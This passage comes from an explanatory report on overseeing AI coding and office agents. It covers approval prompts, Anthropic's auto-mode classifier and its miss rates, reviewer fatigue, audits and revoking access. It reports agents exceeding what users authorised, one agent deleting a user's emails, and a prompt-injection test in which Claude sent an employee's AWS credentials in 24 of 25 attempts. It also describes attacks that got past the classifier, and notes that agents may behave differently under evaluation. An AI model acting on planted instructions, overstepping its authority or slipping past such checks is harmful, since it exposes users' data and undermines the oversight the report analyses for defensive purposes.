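| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

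Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. Half of the requests were harmful, so the volunteers had more reason to be alert than a reviewer who sees one harmful request in a hundred.

Some users stop approving individual steps and instead watch the work as a whole. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. This works if the user can follow what the agent is doing and stop it in time. Summer Yue noticed at once that her agent was deleting emails, but still had to run to her computer to stop it.

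### A model that answers the prompts

A company can reduce permission prompts by making more actions safe enough to run without approval. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent write inside the project folder but denies network access by default. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that this cut prompts by 84% in Anthropic's own use. The protection doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but a sandbox can't determine whether a payment is appropriate.

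Anthropic has also given many of the remaining decisions to a model. Its auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the procedure:

1. Actions that only read run immediately, as do edits to files inside the project folder.
2. Other actions that the user's own narrow rules don't already allow go to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block them. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools.
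3. A fast first check errs on the side of blocking. A slower second check reconsiders only the actions that the first one flagged.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

Withholding tool results keeps most planted text away from the classifier, and withholding the agent's explanations prevents the agent from arguing for a bad action. These are the published error rates, from different tests:

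| Actions tested | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands given to the 1,053 testers | Missed 11%, while people missed 86% |

The second test covered only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

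A model approver is another form of language-based control, because its verdict depends on how a model interprets the user's words. A targeted attack by wunderwuzzi succeeded against auto mode in most of a small number of runs. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a separate stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of dangerous actions. The test's 128 scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary work. But the test did expose a gap, because many of the risky changes were file edits that never reached the classifier.

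Even so, auto mode is more consistent than people over a long session. In the study with paid testers, people blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. But for many users the alternative is no review at all, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions had been starting with permission checks switched off. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

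### Three hundred requests a day

Suppose the wholesale company runs 30 agents, each of which takes 200 actions a day, and sends 5% of those actions to one reviewer:

```
30 agents × 200 actions × 5% = 300 requests a day
```

At the median times that Hossain and colleagues measured, 300 decisions would take about 1.4 hours with the shortest prompt and 2.8 hours with the one that states the consequence. The reviewer has time for this but probably can't stay attentive enough. If three of the 300 requests were harmful, the reviewer would approve an average of 1.7 of them with the shortest prompt and 0.7 with the best one. With the best prompt, the reviewer would also refuse about 42 legitimate requests. These estimates are probably optimistic, because the volunteers made only 12 decisions each. If the reviewer's catch rate fell to the 5% that Anthropic measured late in a session, the reviewer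 would approve nearly all the harmful requests.

If the company sent only 0.5% of actions to the reviewer, the reviewer would get 30 requests a day. Spending five minutes on each, long enough to phone a supplier, would take two and a half hours.

The company then has to choose those 30 well. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's IMDA, recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions. Its examples of irreversible actions include payments and messages. If the accounts agent needed approval for each of these, the reviewer would again face hundreds of prompts. Code should therefore clear any payment that matches a purchase order and goes to the account on file. A person should decide on a new bank account, a contract the company has never had before, or a payment that matches no order.

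An undo period is usually better than an approval prompt for mistakes that are easy to reverse. Dayos, a company whose approach IMDA describes, sorted its IT requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether it could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and someone later audits a sample. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

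An approval is most valuable when the approver has information that the agent lacks. A reviewer who reads only the fraudster's email and the agent's summary of it is judging the same text as the agent. The bank-details change deserves a person's time because the reviewer can call the supplier on the number already on file and learn something new.

The agent must not choose which actions need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, leaves that choice to the system's designers or operators. IMDA adds that the system should refuse an action if no reviewer can be reached. It also suggests tracking how often reviewers reject requests and how quickly they respond, since few rejections and fast answers may indicate rubber-stamping. But few rejections may also mean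 that the requests deserved approval. A more direct test is to insert a fake harmful request, as Anthropic did, and see whether the reviewer stops it.

### Can a company supervise agents like employees?

When 30 requests a day go to a person for approval, the other 5,970 actions go ahead without it. Companies face the same problem with staff, because no manager could approve everything their employees do.

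People who defend the comparison with employees point out that companies already get acceptable results from workers who make mistakes and sometimes steal. Amazon made a similar argument after the Kiro outage. In an internal Anthropic test in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, which hid an instruction to send the employee's AWS credentials to an outside address among its setup steps. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts, and Anthropic comments that a human contractor given the same script would have done so too.

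Official guidance partly supports this view. The Australian Signals Directorate advises companies to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, but warns that controls designed for people "do not always translate effectively" to agents.

Companies need to vet agents differently from employees. A company can check a clerk's references, but it can test an agent thousands of times before giving it any real work. The results apply to every copy with the same model, instructions and tools, but may no longer apply once any of these changes. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that agents may behave differently during evaluation. It recommends expanding an agent's access in stages, much as an employer might during a clerk's probation.

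Separation of duties works almost unchanged, because access control can enforce it. The wholesale company could let one agent read supplier emails and another make payments, and pass only a few restricted values between them, as in the map-reduce design. The two agents need separate credentials, since an attacker who misled the first could otherwise use its login to make payments.

Two-person approval loses much of its value when both approvers are copies of one model. Its strength depends on how often they make the same mistake:

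```
chance that both miss  =  chance that the first misses
                          × chance that the second misses what the first missed
```

If two clerks each miss 10% of frauds and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1%, but if the second clerk misses 90% of what the first missed, both miss 9%. Copies of one model are likely to be closer to the second case. The attack in Anthropic's phishing test succeeded 24 times in 25, so two fresh copies given the same prompt would both have sent the credentials about 92% of the time. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well for high stakes. Approval by several agents adds little unless they use different models or different information.

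Adding a person doesn't fully solve the problem. In Anthropic's study, the testers caught about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that it missed, where a second check was most needed.

Audit works on agents if the logs are complete and the auditor doesn't rely on the agent's own account of its work. The Australian Signals Directorate advises denying agents write access to their logs and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. Auditors can read only a sample, which suits some faults better than others. If they check a random 2% of the company's 6,000 daily actions, they have a 2% chance of finding a single fraudulent payment. If the same fault affects 100 actions, the chance of finding at least one is much higher:

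```
1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%
```

Because copies of an agent repeat each other's mistakes, checking a sample of their work may reveal faults sooner than it would with a clerk. But an agent can repeat a mistake hundreds of times before the auditor starts work, so the company still needs limits that take effect immediately, such as a daily cap on payments.

A company can revoke an agent's access more easily than a person's. If the agent has its own credentials, the company can cut it off in seconds, without notice or a hearing. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, uses a separate token for each session, which the company can cancel without affecting the user's login. Cutting off access doesn't remove the cause of the problem, however. Anthropic warns that planted instructions can survive in an agent's saved memory and load again when it restarts. Stopping agents can also disrupt more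 work than dismissing one clerk. If the fault is in the model, the company may have to stop all 30 agents at once, so it needs people who can still do the work.

Sanctions don't work on the agent itself, because nothing deters it the way the prospect of dismissal or prosecution deters some clerks. Further training comes after the loss, and the company that suffered the loss usually doesn't control that training. Liability can still influence the people and companies involved. IMDA holds organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, accountable for what the agents do. Blaming the reviewer who clicked "approve" for the 300th time that day would change little, since the reviewer didn't choose the number of requests or what the prompts showed, whereas the manager who gave the agent permission to change bank details can revoke it.
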